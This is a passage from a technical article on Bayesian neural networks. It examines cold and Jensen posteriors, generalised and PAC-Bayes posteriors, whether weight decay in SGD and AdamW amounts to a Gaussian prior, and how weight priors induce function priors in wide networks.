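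For any one batch, the softmax outputs still sum to 1, but the same example has a different loss in every batch, and training averages over these random groupings. Wenzel and colleagues treat the choice of batch as an extra random variable, which leads to the same difficulty as with dropout and augmentation.

Language models look like a much worse case, since neighbouring words are anything but independent. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, and its training loss is the cross-entropy of each token given the ones before it. By the chain rule of probability,

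$$-\log p(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},w),$$

which holds for any joint distribution, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. Adding the losses within a document therefore needs no independence assumption, as long as the model has all the earlier tokens as context. If the loss is an average over tokens, the $n$ in the prior-variance formula is the number of tokens. Averaging within each document first, and then over documents, is a different objective. It raises each document's likelihood to a power that shrinks with the document's length.

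The chain rule would also cover a second document, but only if the model had the first one in its context. Training normally treats separate documents as independent given the weights. If two news sites publish the same agency story, someone who has read one copy can predict the other almost perfectly, yet the summed loss counts both at full weight. Removing exact copies from the training text still leaves translations, paraphrases and articles that draw on a common source. The posterior is therefore narrower than the evidence warrants, and calculating how much narrower requires a model of how documents are related.

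### Dropout and data augmentation

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Data augmentation changes the input at random instead. In both cases the prediction depends on a random quantity $z$, the set of active units or the choice of crop. A probabilistic model that includes $z$ would average the probabilities over it and then take the logarithm. Training takes the logarithm first and averages afterwards. Jensen's inequality relates the two:

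$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y \mid x, z, w)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p(y \mid x, z, w)\big].$$

Wenzel and colleagues call the distribution built from the right-hand side a "Jensen posterior". It multiplies the prior by the exponential of the averaged log-probability for each example:

$$p_J(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, z, w)\big]\Big).$$

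Training with dropout or data augmentation plus an L2 penalty searches for the peak of a function of the weights, the prior multiplied by one factor per example. With a proper prior, this function defines a legitimate distribution over weights once normalized. But the factor for each example isn't a likelihood, because it is a geometric mean of the label's probabilities across dropout masks or augmentations, and such means generally don't sum to 1 over the labels.

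Suppose an image has two possible classes and two equally likely crops, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the first crop and 0.5 on the second. The ordinary averages for the two classes are 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1. The geometric means are 0.671 and 0.224, which sum to 0.894. If the network gave 0.7 on both crops, the geometric means would also sum to 1. The sum of the geometric means therefore depends on how much the predictions differ between crops, and that difference depends on the weights.

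Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, make the same objection to the standard augmented loss and describe two repairs. The first averages the probabilities over crops before taking the logarithm, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 in the example. The second averages the network's scores and then applies the softmax, which gives 0.75, the same as dividing the correct class's geometric mean, 0.671, by the sum of the geometric means over all classes, 0.894. Both define a valid distribution over labels. Both also need several crops of each image per training step, because with a single crop they reduce to the standard loss.

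They also reject the idea that augmentation supplies more data. Treating every crop as a separate example assumes independent labels, which would be reasonable if a different person had labelled each crop. In practice, one person labels the original and every crop inherits that label. An image has infinitely many rotations even within a narrow range, so counting each as a data point would make the prior irrelevant.

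Wenzel and colleagues' theory of Jensen posteriors implies that one shouldn't adjust $n$ for augmentation, but elsewhere in the paper they say that counting augmented data five times is approximately justified. The first position is better supported because it follows from a model in which each image has one label.

As with label smoothing, changing the prior can force a Jensen posterior into Bayesian form. Multiplying the prior, for each example, by the ratio of the geometric to the ordinary average exactly corrects for the difference between the two averages. That ratio depends on the training images and their labels. Wenzel and colleagues use a related construction and admit that it is in a sense vacuous, because reweighting the prior in this way can produce any posterior.

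Even a classifier trained without these techniques may have the wrong likelihood for its data. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that filtering, labelling and cleaning shape image datasets, whereas the standard likelihood treats each label as a simple draw from the network's probabilities. Experiments are needed to determine how far this mismatch or augmentation explains the good results at low temperatures.

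### Posteriors without a likelihood

A loss that fails the test can still define a distribution over weights. Write $\hat L(w)$ for the average loss on the training data, without the penalty. The generalised posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior, is

$$q_\beta(w) \propto p(w)\,e^{-\beta \hat L(w)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the data count relative to the prior. If the loss happens to be a negative log-likelihood, $\beta = n$ gives the Bayes posterior, and other values give a tempered posterior with $T = n/\beta$.

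Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that this is a rational way to update beliefs even without a model of the data. They define the quantity of interest as whatever minimises the expected loss on the unknown population. For example, the median minimises expected absolute error. A person can have beliefs about the median before seeing data, and should revise them afterwards, even if they can't describe the data's full distribution. For a network, the quantity of interest is the weights with the lowest expected loss on new examples.

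Their main requirement is coherence, meaning that updating on one observation and then another must give the same answer as updating on both together. They look for the distribution $q$ that minimises the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, and prove that coherence forces the penalty to be the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The solution then follows from one identity:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\hat L(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) - \log \int p(w)\,e^{-\beta \hat L(w)}\,dw .$$

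The last term does not involve $q$, and the divergence from $q$ to $q_\beta$ is smallest when the two are equal.

McAlinn and Takanashi accept the formula but argue that a generalised posterior is a belief about the world only if the loss is a log-likelihood. Otherwise, they say, it is a randomised decision rule, which chooses weights at random in a way that balances low loss against closeness to a default, and the "prior" is that default. They point out that someone who only wanted to minimise expected loss would choose the single best weight vector instead of randomising, so all of the spread comes from the penalty for moving away from the default.

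The disagreement is partly about what counts as a belief, but it also affects how models are compared. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the integral in the identity above is the probability of the observed labels, which MacKay used to compare models. With a general loss, adding a constant to the loss on the observed data leaves the posterior unchanged but rescales the integral. Two research groups could then have identical posteriors but report conflicting evidence for their models. McAlinn and Takanashi instead recommend comparing models by how well they predict new data.

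Related examples remain a problem under both interpretations. The coherence argument relies on summing losses across observations, and McAlinn and Takanashi warn that their justification for the Kullback-Leibler penalty does not hold for dependent time series and other data without a credible independence structure.

PAC-Bayes theory justifies the same distribution without treating it as a belief. Its theorems bound the expected loss on new data for networks drawn at random from a distribution $q$. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, work with a bound that, for losses between $a$ and $b$, takes the form

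$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[\hat L] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \log(1/\delta)}{\beta} + \frac{\beta\,(b-a)^2}{2n} .$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss on new examples, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set. The proof requires independent examples from a fixed population, and a prior and a $\beta$ chosen before seeing them. It doesn't require the prior to represent anyone's actual beliefs or the loss to be a log-likelihood. For a given $\beta$, the distribution with the lowest bound is the generalised posterior. Germain and colleagues show that with a negative log-likelihood and $\beta=n$, the generalised posterior is the Bayes posterior.

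That link gives $T=1$ less support than it seems to. At $\beta = n$ the last term of the bound is $(b-a)^2/2$, which doesn't shrink as data accumulate. For a loss between 0 and 4 it equals 8, twice the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. At $\beta=\sqrt{n}$ and 50,000 examples the term falls to 0.036, but the temperature is then about 224, and the Kullback-Leibler term is 224 times larger than at $\beta=n$. The best trade-off depends on how far the posterior has to move from the prior. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and Germain and colleagues extend the result to some unbounded losses, but at $\beta=n$ a constant term remains. The Bayes posterior may still predict well, but the bound is too loose to show it.

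The bound also concerns the average loss of individual networks, whereas a Bayesian averages the networks' predictions and then computes the loss. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of the averaged prediction is no higher than the average log loss, so the bound covers it too. But the distribution that minimises the bound need not give the best averaged prediction. Masegosa's objection to the Bayes posterior under misspecification rests on this difference between the two losses.

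### Choosing the scale without a likelihood

With a likelihood, the model fixes $\beta$ at $n$. With a general loss, one can multiply the loss by ten, divide $\beta$ by ten and get the same distribution, so the loss alone doesn't determine $\beta$. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) makes the choice explicit for neural networks. For cross-entropy, it recovers the standard posterior at $\beta=n$ and uses $\beta=1$ for a generalised posterior based on the mean loss. This deliberate choice of $\beta=1$ gives the same distribution as forgetting the factor of $n$.

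The scale matters most when someone intends to act on the resulting probabilities. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) holds that a generalised posterior keeps its probabilistic meaning only if its user would offer bets at the odds it implies, which requires calibrating the loss against the prior. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to calibrate it but do not recommend one over the others. One can match the posterior's intervals to ordinary confidence intervals, treat the scale as another unknown with its own prior, or decide how many observations the prior should count for.

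Another of their proposals equates the expected loss from one observation with the expected penalty from the prior. For a single unknown mean with squared error and a Gaussian prior, this gives the multiplier $1/2\sigma^2$, the same as in the Gaussian likelihood. The rule transfers poorly to neural networks, because under an independent Gaussian prior the expected penalty is $1/2$ per weight. For a network with $P$ weights and one output, the multiplier is therefore $P$ times the one in the Gaussian likelihood, which corresponds to a temperature of $1/P$ and is equivalent to counting each example $P$ times.

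With label smoothing, dropout or augmentation, the distribution at $T=1$ is not a Bayes posterior for the stated model and prior, though people still say "$T=1$" because the loss resembles cross-entropy and seems to have the same units. If a network trained with such a loss predicts best at another temperature, that alone doesn't contradict Bayesian theory. The resemblance also isn't enough for Aitchison's averaging theorem to apply, because the theorem assumes that the labels come from the distribution in the likelihood.

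## Does weight decay act as a Gaussian prior during training?

In plain gradient descent on a network without normalisation layers, weight decay acts exactly as a Gaussian prior. Here and below, the penalty is $(\lambda/2)\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the implied prior variance is $s^2 = 1/(n\lambda)$. Each step descends the gradient of the negative log-posterior, divided by $n$. If the weights converge, they converge to a point where the gradients of the log-likelihood and the log-prior cancel.

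In a classifier, whether a best set of weights exists can depend on the prior. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, point out that when a network can classify every training example correctly, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow, so without decay they grow forever. Suppose a classifier has one weight and gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$ on every example. Without decay, its loss has no minimum. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the minimum is at $w = 3.4$, where the probability is 0.97, and with $\lambda = 0.001$ it is at $w = 5.2$, where the probability is 0.995. The smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a wider prior, which allows more confident predictions, as expected under the Bayesian reading.

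Even in this simple case, the conversion depends on how the software defines decay. Some recipes shrink the weights by a fixed fraction $\delta$ at each step, regardless of the learning rate $\eta$. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that the equivalent L2 coefficient is then $\delta/\eta$. The implied prior variance is $\eta/(n\delta)$, so halving the learning rate halves the variance.

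### Weights whose size does not matter

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, such as batch normalisation. Doubling all the weights feeding a batch-normalised unit doubles its weighted sums, but it also doubles the batch mean and standard deviation used to normalise them, so the output stays the same. The weights are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying them by any positive number doesn't change the function.

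For such weights, the prior variance has no effect on the predictions. Write a group of $d$ scale-invariant weights as $w = ru$, where $r$ is the norm and $u$ is a direction, a vector of length 1. The likelihood depends only on $u$, and the Gaussian prior depends only on $r$. Changing to these coordinates adds a factor $r^{d-1}$, because a larger sphere has more surface, and the posterior becomes

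$$p(r, u \mid D) \;\propto\; \Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, u)\Big] \; r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2s^2}.$$

The expression splits into one factor for the direction and one for the norm. All directions are equally probable under the prior, and the data make some more probable than others. The variance $s^2$ appears only in the factor for the norm, which the data do not affect, so prior variances of 0.005 and 500 give the same posterior over functions. Cold and tempered posteriors at the same temperature also agree on the directions, because they differ only in the width of the prior.

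The penalised loss has no minimum. Along any direction $u$ it equals $\hat L(u) + \lambda r^2/2$, where $\hat L$ is the average loss without the penalty. This keeps falling as $r$ shrinks towards zero, but it is undefined at $r=0$ because the normalisation layer would divide by zero. So there is no MAP estimate. (Real software adds a small constant to the denominator, which breaks the invariance for very small weights.) The posterior is still a proper distribution, but nearly all of its probability is at norms close to $s\sqrt d$. With 10,000 weights and $s = 0.07$, a typical posterior sample has a norm of about 7, although the density is highest next to the origin.

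Real networks also have weights that no normalisation layer follows, usually including the final layer, and the prior variance still matters for these. The invariance may partly explain why Izmailov and colleagues could vary the prior variance so widely without hurting their sampler, since their image classifier contains normalisation layers. They suggest another explanation, which is that a wide prior already favours very confident classifiers, so widening it further barely changes probabilities close to 0 or 1.

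Scale invariance causes problems for methods that build a posterior around one trained network. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) examines one that fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. If all the weights share one prior variance, the error bars depend on the norm at which training stopped, even though that norm doesn't affect the predictions. The paper proposes a separate prior variance for each normalised group of weights. The best variance for each group then grows with the square of the group's norm, which cancels the norm's effect on the error bars.

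### Why the coefficient still changes training

Even if $\lambda$ has no effect on the posterior over functions, in practice it has a large effect on the trained network because it changes the size of the optimizer's steps.

Since changing the norm leaves the loss as it was, the gradient has no component along $w$. Each gradient step is perpendicular to the weights and therefore lengthens them, while decay multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $g$ for the gradient on the current batch, Pythagoras' theorem gives

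$$\lVert w_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

The norm settles where growth and shrinkage cancel. When $\eta\lambda$ is small, this happens at

$$\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}\;\lVert g\rVert, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\eta\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The second expression is the length of a step relative to the length of the weights, which is approximately the angle in radians by which each step rotates them. Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019) derive both formulas in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* and call this quantity the effective learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, it is 0.01. Quadrupling either $\eta$ or $\lambda$ doubles it. Raising one and lowering the other by the same factor does not change it.

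A gradient at norm $r$ is $1/r$ times the gradient at norm 1. Substituting this into the equation shows that $\lVert w\rVert^4$ approaches its equilibrium value over about $1/(4\eta\lambda)$ steps. That is 5,000 steps in the example, and 50,000 after a tenfold cut in the learning rate, so a run may well end before the norm settles. The formula also assumes gradients of steady size, which the randomness of small batches helps to maintain.

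The same substitution gives an equilibrium norm proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, whereas the typical norm under the posterior is $s\sqrt d = \sqrt{d/(n\lambda)}$. Cutting $\lambda$ by a factor of 16 makes the posterior's typical norm four times as large, but the trained network's norm only twice as large. The trained norm also depends on the learning rate, which does not appear in the posterior.

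The fourth-root relation goes back to van Laarhoven's *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017). He trained a small batch-normalised network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with many combinations of $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Where training had time to converge, the norm of the first layer roughly followed the formula, and the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$. When he reset every weight vector to length 1 after each step, $\lambda$ had almost no effect except at very large values. The paper gives the effective learning rate as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. This is apparently a slip, because its own definition, $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, leads to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Chiley and colleagues also criticise the paper for ignoring the dependence of the batch statistics on the weights when it treats the gradient, but correcting this doesn't change how the norm scales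 with $\eta$ and $\lambda$.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested whether the effective learning rate could explain the improvement in test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 73.6% to 77.7% under SGD. Most of the benefit remained when they applied decay only to the layers followed by batch normalisation, where a prior variance is meaningless. Applying it only to the final layer, where a prior could matter, gave little benefit.

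They then trained a network without decay, but after each epoch rescaled every layer to the norm it had in the run with decay. This rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged and affects only the relative size of later steps. It closed almost all of the accuracy gap, and adding decay to the final layer closed the rest. The network therefore got nearly all of the benefit without a penalty in the objective, and thus without a prior. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to gradient noise, which has more influence when the steps are larger.

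D'Angelo and colleagues extend this explanation to networks that are not scale-invariant. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value in every run. Three of the runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and hence the same posterior density, but their test errors differed. The runs that started with a large learning rate did best. This difference in test error at equal penalised loss is direct evidence that the objective alone doesn't determine how well a network generalises. They conjecture, with experimental support, that decay stops the training loss from reaching zero, which keeps the gradients noisy, and that the noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

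### How AdamW departs from the L2 penalty

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. They usually use an optimiser based on Adam, which keeps a running average $m_j$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_j$, of its squared gradient. Each step subtracts $\eta\, m_j/\sqrt{v_j}$ from the weight, apart from small corrections. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_j}$ makes the steps similar in size whether a weight's gradients are large or small.

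Adding an L2 penalty to the loss puts $\lambda w_j$ into the gradient, so Adam divides the penalty by $\sqrt{v_j}$ as well. Suppose two weights both equal 0.5 and their gradients are typically 0.1 and 0.001. The penalty then pulls the second weight towards zero about 100 times as hard as the first. Loshchilov and Hutter's alternative, AdamW, keeps the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks all weights by the same fraction, which is called decoupled weight decay:

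$$w_j \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_j - \eta\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}} .$$

In their image-classification experiments, this reduced test error by about 15% relative to Adam with the L2 penalty. Yet Adam with the L2 penalty is the version that matches the Gaussian prior. If it converges, it converges to a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, because rescaling a gradient doesn't change where it is zero.

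AdamW comes to rest somewhere else. Setting the change in $w_j$ to zero, with $m_j$ equal to the gradient of the average loss, gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat L}{\partial w_j} + \lambda\sqrt{v_j}\;w_j = 0 .$$

A Gaussian prior with variance $s_j^2$ would contribute $w_j/(n s_j^2)$ in place of the second term. The two agree only if $s_j^2 = 1/(n\lambda\sqrt{v_j})$, so each weight must have its own variance, smaller where gradients are larger. If $v_j$ were constant, this would be a valid Gaussian prior, and Loshchilov and Hutter prove a result of this kind for optimisers with fixed rescaling. But $v_j$ changes at every step and depends on the training labels. No distribution specified before seeing the data has these variances, so the decay is not the gradient of a fixed log-prior.

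Multiplying the loss by a constant scales $m_j$ and $\sqrt{v_j}$ equally, so AdamW takes the same steps, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant. Summing the per-sample losses therefore produces the same training run as averaging them, but the conversion formulas would give that run two different priors, with variances that differ by a factor of $n$.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, analysed what AdamW optimises when every step uses the whole dataset. Without batch noise, $\sqrt{v_j}$ approaches the absolute value of the gradient, so $m_j/\sqrt{v_j}$ approaches $+1$ or $-1$ unless the gradient is zero. A weight at rest therefore either has zero gradient or sits at $\pm 1/\lambda$, where the gradient step away from zero and the decay cancel. They prove that, under mild conditions on its settings, if AdamW converges, it converges to a stationary point of the unpenalised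 loss subject to $|w_j| \le 1/\lambda$ for every weight. If the loss is convex, that point is the constrained minimum.

In the one-weight network with four labels averaging 2, an L2 coefficient of $1/4$ gives the MAP estimate of 1.6. AdamW with $\lambda = 1/4$ only keeps the weight between $-4$ and 4. Since 2 lies within those bounds, AdamW settles at 2, the maximum-likelihood estimate, if it converges.

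One could call the end point of training a MAP estimate under a uniform prior on the range from $-1/\lambda$ to $1/\lambda$, but that prior does not describe the updates during training. It adds no gradient inside the range, whereas AdamW shrinks every weight at every step.

The bound of $1/\lambda$ is approximate in practice. A step usually adds no more than about $\eta$ to a weight, while decay removes $\eta\lambda|w_j|$, so the two balance at the bound, $|w_j| = 1/\lambda$. Individual steps can exceed $\eta$ if $v_j$ averages over many more steps than $m_j$ does. Xie and Li trained a small language model on full batches with $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. Its largest weight settled near or below the bound with three settings of the averaging lengths, but not with Adam's default values. With noisy batches, most weights should stay far inside the bound, because the noise increases $v_j$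 and makes the average step much smaller than $\eta$.

### Reading λ = 0.1 as a prior

AdamW is still the reference optimiser for language models, according to a survey by Ranganath (2026), *Navigating LLM Valley*, and many published training runs use $\lambda = 0.1$. Suppose someone reads that value as an L2 coefficient for a model trained on $10^{12}$ tokens. The average loss is over tokens, so

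$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n\lambda} = \frac{1}{10^{12}\times 0.1} = 10^{-11}, \qquad s \approx 3\times 10^{-6}.$$

Weights in real networks are thousands of times larger than the implied prior's standard deviation. Standard initialisation gives each weight a typical size of about one over the square root of its fan-in. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this is $1/64$, or about 0.016, which is about 5,000 standard deviations from the prior's mean.

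The mismatch is just as clear in the objective. For a model with 7 billion weights of that size, the penalty $(\lambda/2)\lVert w\rVert^2$ is about 85,000 per token, whereas guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. If training minimised the penalised loss, it would shrink the weights even if the model could then no longer predict text.

AdamW's rescaling accounts for most of the discrepancy. Training often caps the length of the gradient at 1, which for 7 billion weights means a typical gradient of at most 0.000012 per weight. Using that figure for $\sqrt{v_j}$ in $s_j^2 = 1/(n\lambda\sqrt{v_j})$ gives a standard deviation of at least 0.0009. This is much closer to the spread of real weights, but it isn't a prior, because it depends on gradients computed from the data.

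### What decay does in language models

Large language models often see most of their training text only once, which leaves little room for overfitting. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text and found almost no gap between training and held-out loss, even without weight decay. Decay still lowered the final training loss when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or 0.3, although a Gaussian prior should make the fit to the training data worse.

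They explain the improvement by the effective learning rate, which for Adam-like optimisers is about $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$. Decay keeps the weights small, so the steps are large relative to them. When they raised the learning rate over time in a run without decay so that $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$ matched the run with decay, the entire loss curve matched too. The match held only in full precision. In bfloat16, a compact number format that reduces training compute, the run without decay broke down midway. In a separate test with longer passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training, while training with decay stayed stable. Decay also keeps the weights in a range that the hardware can handle, a benefit with no counterpart in the prior.

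A second account concerns averaging. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrite the AdamW step as

$$w_j \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_j + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}\right),$$

which is the formula for an exponential moving average, where recent terms count most and older ones fade. The weights are thus a running average of rescaled gradients over roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. At the learning rate of 0.0006 in the GPT-2 experiments, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives an averaging time of about 17,000 steps, a third of the run. A smaller $\lambda$ averages over more data, which reduces noise but keeps older, staler gradients.

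Wang and Aitchison found that the best averaging time, measured in epochs, changes little with the size of the dataset. With $N$ training examples, batches of $B$ and an averaging time of $\tau$ epochs, this gives

$$\lambda = \frac{B}{\eta\, N\, \tau}.$$

They trained image classifiers on between 80,000 and 1.28 million images, and a 124-million-parameter language model on a quarter, a half and all of a text collection. The best $\lambda$ fell as the dataset grew. It rose with the network's width, provided they lowered the learning rate in proportion to the width, as is common practice.

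A Gaussian prior can explain the direction of the trends with dataset size and width, but not the size of $\lambda$. A fixed prior requires $\lambda$ to fall as $1/n$, and a prior variance of one over the fan-in requires it to rise with width. But with a fan-in of 4,096 and $10^{12}$ tokens, that prior gives $\lambda = 4\times10^{-9}$ instead of 0.1. The averaging rule also contains the learning rate, which no prior does. For fully scale-invariant networks, Wang and Aitchison prove that doubling $\lambda$ leaves the function unchanged at every step if one also halves the learning rate and the initial weights and doubles the stabilising constant. The two trends therefore don't favour the prior over the averaging account, and the role of the learning rate is evidence against the prior.

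Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that the best value also depends on what happens after pretraining, the initial training on general text. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different decay settings and then fine-tuned them on new tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, $\lambda = 0.6$ gave the lowest held-out loss after pretraining, but $\lambda = 1.0$ gave the best reasoning results after fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per parameter, the corresponding values were 0.1 and 0.3. Some models with a worse pretraining loss therefore did better after fine-tuning, and treating weight decay as a prior for the pretraining data gives no reason to expect this.

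The same experiments qualify the claim by D'Angelo and colleagues that decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. Han and colleagues report that stronger decay also reduced overfitting. They cite other work in which stronger decay improved the loss of language models trained for several passes over their data. Decay can evidently limit overfitting in language models, but that doesn't make it a Gaussian prior.

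If decay mainly controls the training process, it need not be constant. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) multiplies $\lambda$ by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, so that decay fades towards the end of training. The experiments used Muon, an optimiser that equalises the strength of each update across the directions of a weight matrix and has replaced AdamW in many projects since 2025. In the largest model, with 932 million parameters, fading decay reached the constant-decay run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Both runs started from $\lambda = 0.1$. Han and colleagues found that weaker decay works better in long training runs, so part of the gain may come from using less decay overall.

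Apte justifies the schedule by noting that constant decay pulls training away from the minimum of the original loss. In one of his examples, gradient descent on a simple quadratic settles short of the minimum. Applied to the one-weight network with $\lambda = 1/4$, his formula gives 1.6, the MAP estimate, instead of the minimum at 2. The purpose of the prior is to produce this shift, which Apte wants to remove. Under plain gradient descent, his schedule would correspond to a prior that widens during training and vanishes in the limit, leaving maximum likelihood.

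### A Bayesian derivation of decoupled decay

A defender of the Bayesian reading can reply that AdamW has its own Bayesian derivation, in Laurence Aitchison's *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (2018). Filtering means tracking a moving quantity from noisy observations. Here, the quantity is the best value of one weight given the current values of all the others. It moves because training keeps changing the other weights, and each new gradient is a noisy observation of it.

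Aitchison assumes that between steps the best value shrinks slightly towards zero and receives a random push:

$$w^*_{t+1} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\Big(1-\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)w^*_t,\; \eta^2\right).$$

This process has a Gaussian long-run distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so a Gaussian prior is built in. The filter alternates between predicting the next value and correcting that prediction. The prediction step multiplies the estimate by $1-\eta^2/2\sigma^2$ and increases its uncertainty by about $\eta^2$. The correction step adds the gradient of the log-likelihood times the current uncertainty. The multiplication is decoupled weight decay, because it acts on the estimate directly and not through the gradient.

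Adam's rescaling comes from the uncertainty in the estimate. A gradient $g$ reduces the estimate's variance $V$ by about $V^2g^2$, while each prediction adds $\eta^2$. The two balance at $V = \eta/\sqrt{g^2}$, which is the step size in Adam. Earlier Bayesian derivations divided by $g^2$ instead of its square root. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm from the newer derivation had an error of 4.84% with a 34-layer network, compared with 5.08% for AdamW and 5.17% for SGD.

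The derivation makes the strong assumptions that uncertainty about each weight is independent of the others and that the log-likelihood is quadratic with the same curvature for every example. It estimates that curvature by the squared gradient. It also uses a convenient random process to model the moving optimum, because Aitchison considers the true dynamics of training intractable.

The decay coefficient that Aitchison uses doesn't come from the derivation either. He replaces $\eta^2/2\sigma^2$ with a free parameter to match common practice. With his settings, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, the theory gives a shrinkage of 0.0005 per step, but the experiments used 0.00005. One version of his algorithm becomes exactly AdamW only as $\sigma^2$ goes to infinity, where the theoretical decay is zero.

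The filter's distribution also differs from the posterior over weights because it describes uncertainty about where one weight should be at the current point in training. The target keeps moving, so that uncertainty never shrinks to zero, however much data arrives. Someone who accepts the derivation has a Bayesian reason to prefer decoupled decay to an L2 penalty inside Adam, but still can't convert AdamW's $\lambda$ into the variance of a prior on the trained weights.

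## What does a Gaussian prior on weights assume about functions?

When a sampler uses an explicit Gaussian prior, someone has to choose the prior variance directly rather than infer it from an optimiser's settings. But people rarely have beliefs about individual weights. They know things about the task, for example that two similar photographs usually show the same kind of object. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal wrote that the prior over a network's parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge".

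The architecture determines how a Gaussian prior on weights translates into a prior on functions. With each weight vector drawn from the prior, the network computes one function, so the prior on weights induces a distribution over functions. This induced prior contains the model's assumptions about the task. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, say that the prior over parameters "has no meaning" in isolation.

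The same Gaussian prior on weights can imply different priors on functions, depending on the architecture. For example, one small network outputs a single weight, $f = w$, and another outputs the product of two weights in series, $f = w_1w_2$. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance 1, both outputs also have mean zero and variance 1. But the product is more likely to be either very close to zero or far from it. It lies within 0.1 of zero 22% of the time, compared with 8% for the single weight, and more than 3 away from zero 2% of the time, compared with 0.3%.

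Small weights don't guarantee a small or simple function either. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the L2 penalty but not the function. Depth also magnifies the effect of rescaling weights. In a 20-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation layers, halving every weight divides the output by about a million.

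### Width and the Gaussian process limit

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, h(u_j \cdot x).$$

All the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero, and each output weight $v_j$ has variance $s_v^2$. The terms of the sum are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = H\, s_v^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[h(u\cdot x)^2\big].$$

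Suppose each hidden unit outputs either $+1$ or $-1$, so its expected squared output is 1. With $s_v^2 = 1$, the network's output $f$ has a standard deviation of 10 for 100 hidden units and 100 for 10,000. If a two-class classifier assigns the first class probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$, this probability falls between 0.05 and 0.95 in 23% of draws from the prior for the narrower network and 2% for the wider one. Adding hidden units therefore makes the prior much more extreme, even when beliefs about the task have not changed.

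Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, showed how to choose priors on weights so that the functions approach a reasonable limit. Here that choice is $s_v^2 = \omega^2/H$, which keeps the output variance at $\omega^2$ for any width. With $\omega = 1$, the predicted probability lies between 0.05 and 0.95 in 99.7% of draws. A variance that shrank faster, such as $1/H^2$, would make the functions shrink to zero as the width grew.

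As $H$ increases, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, and its covariance function, or kernel, describes how closely the outputs at two inputs tend to agree:

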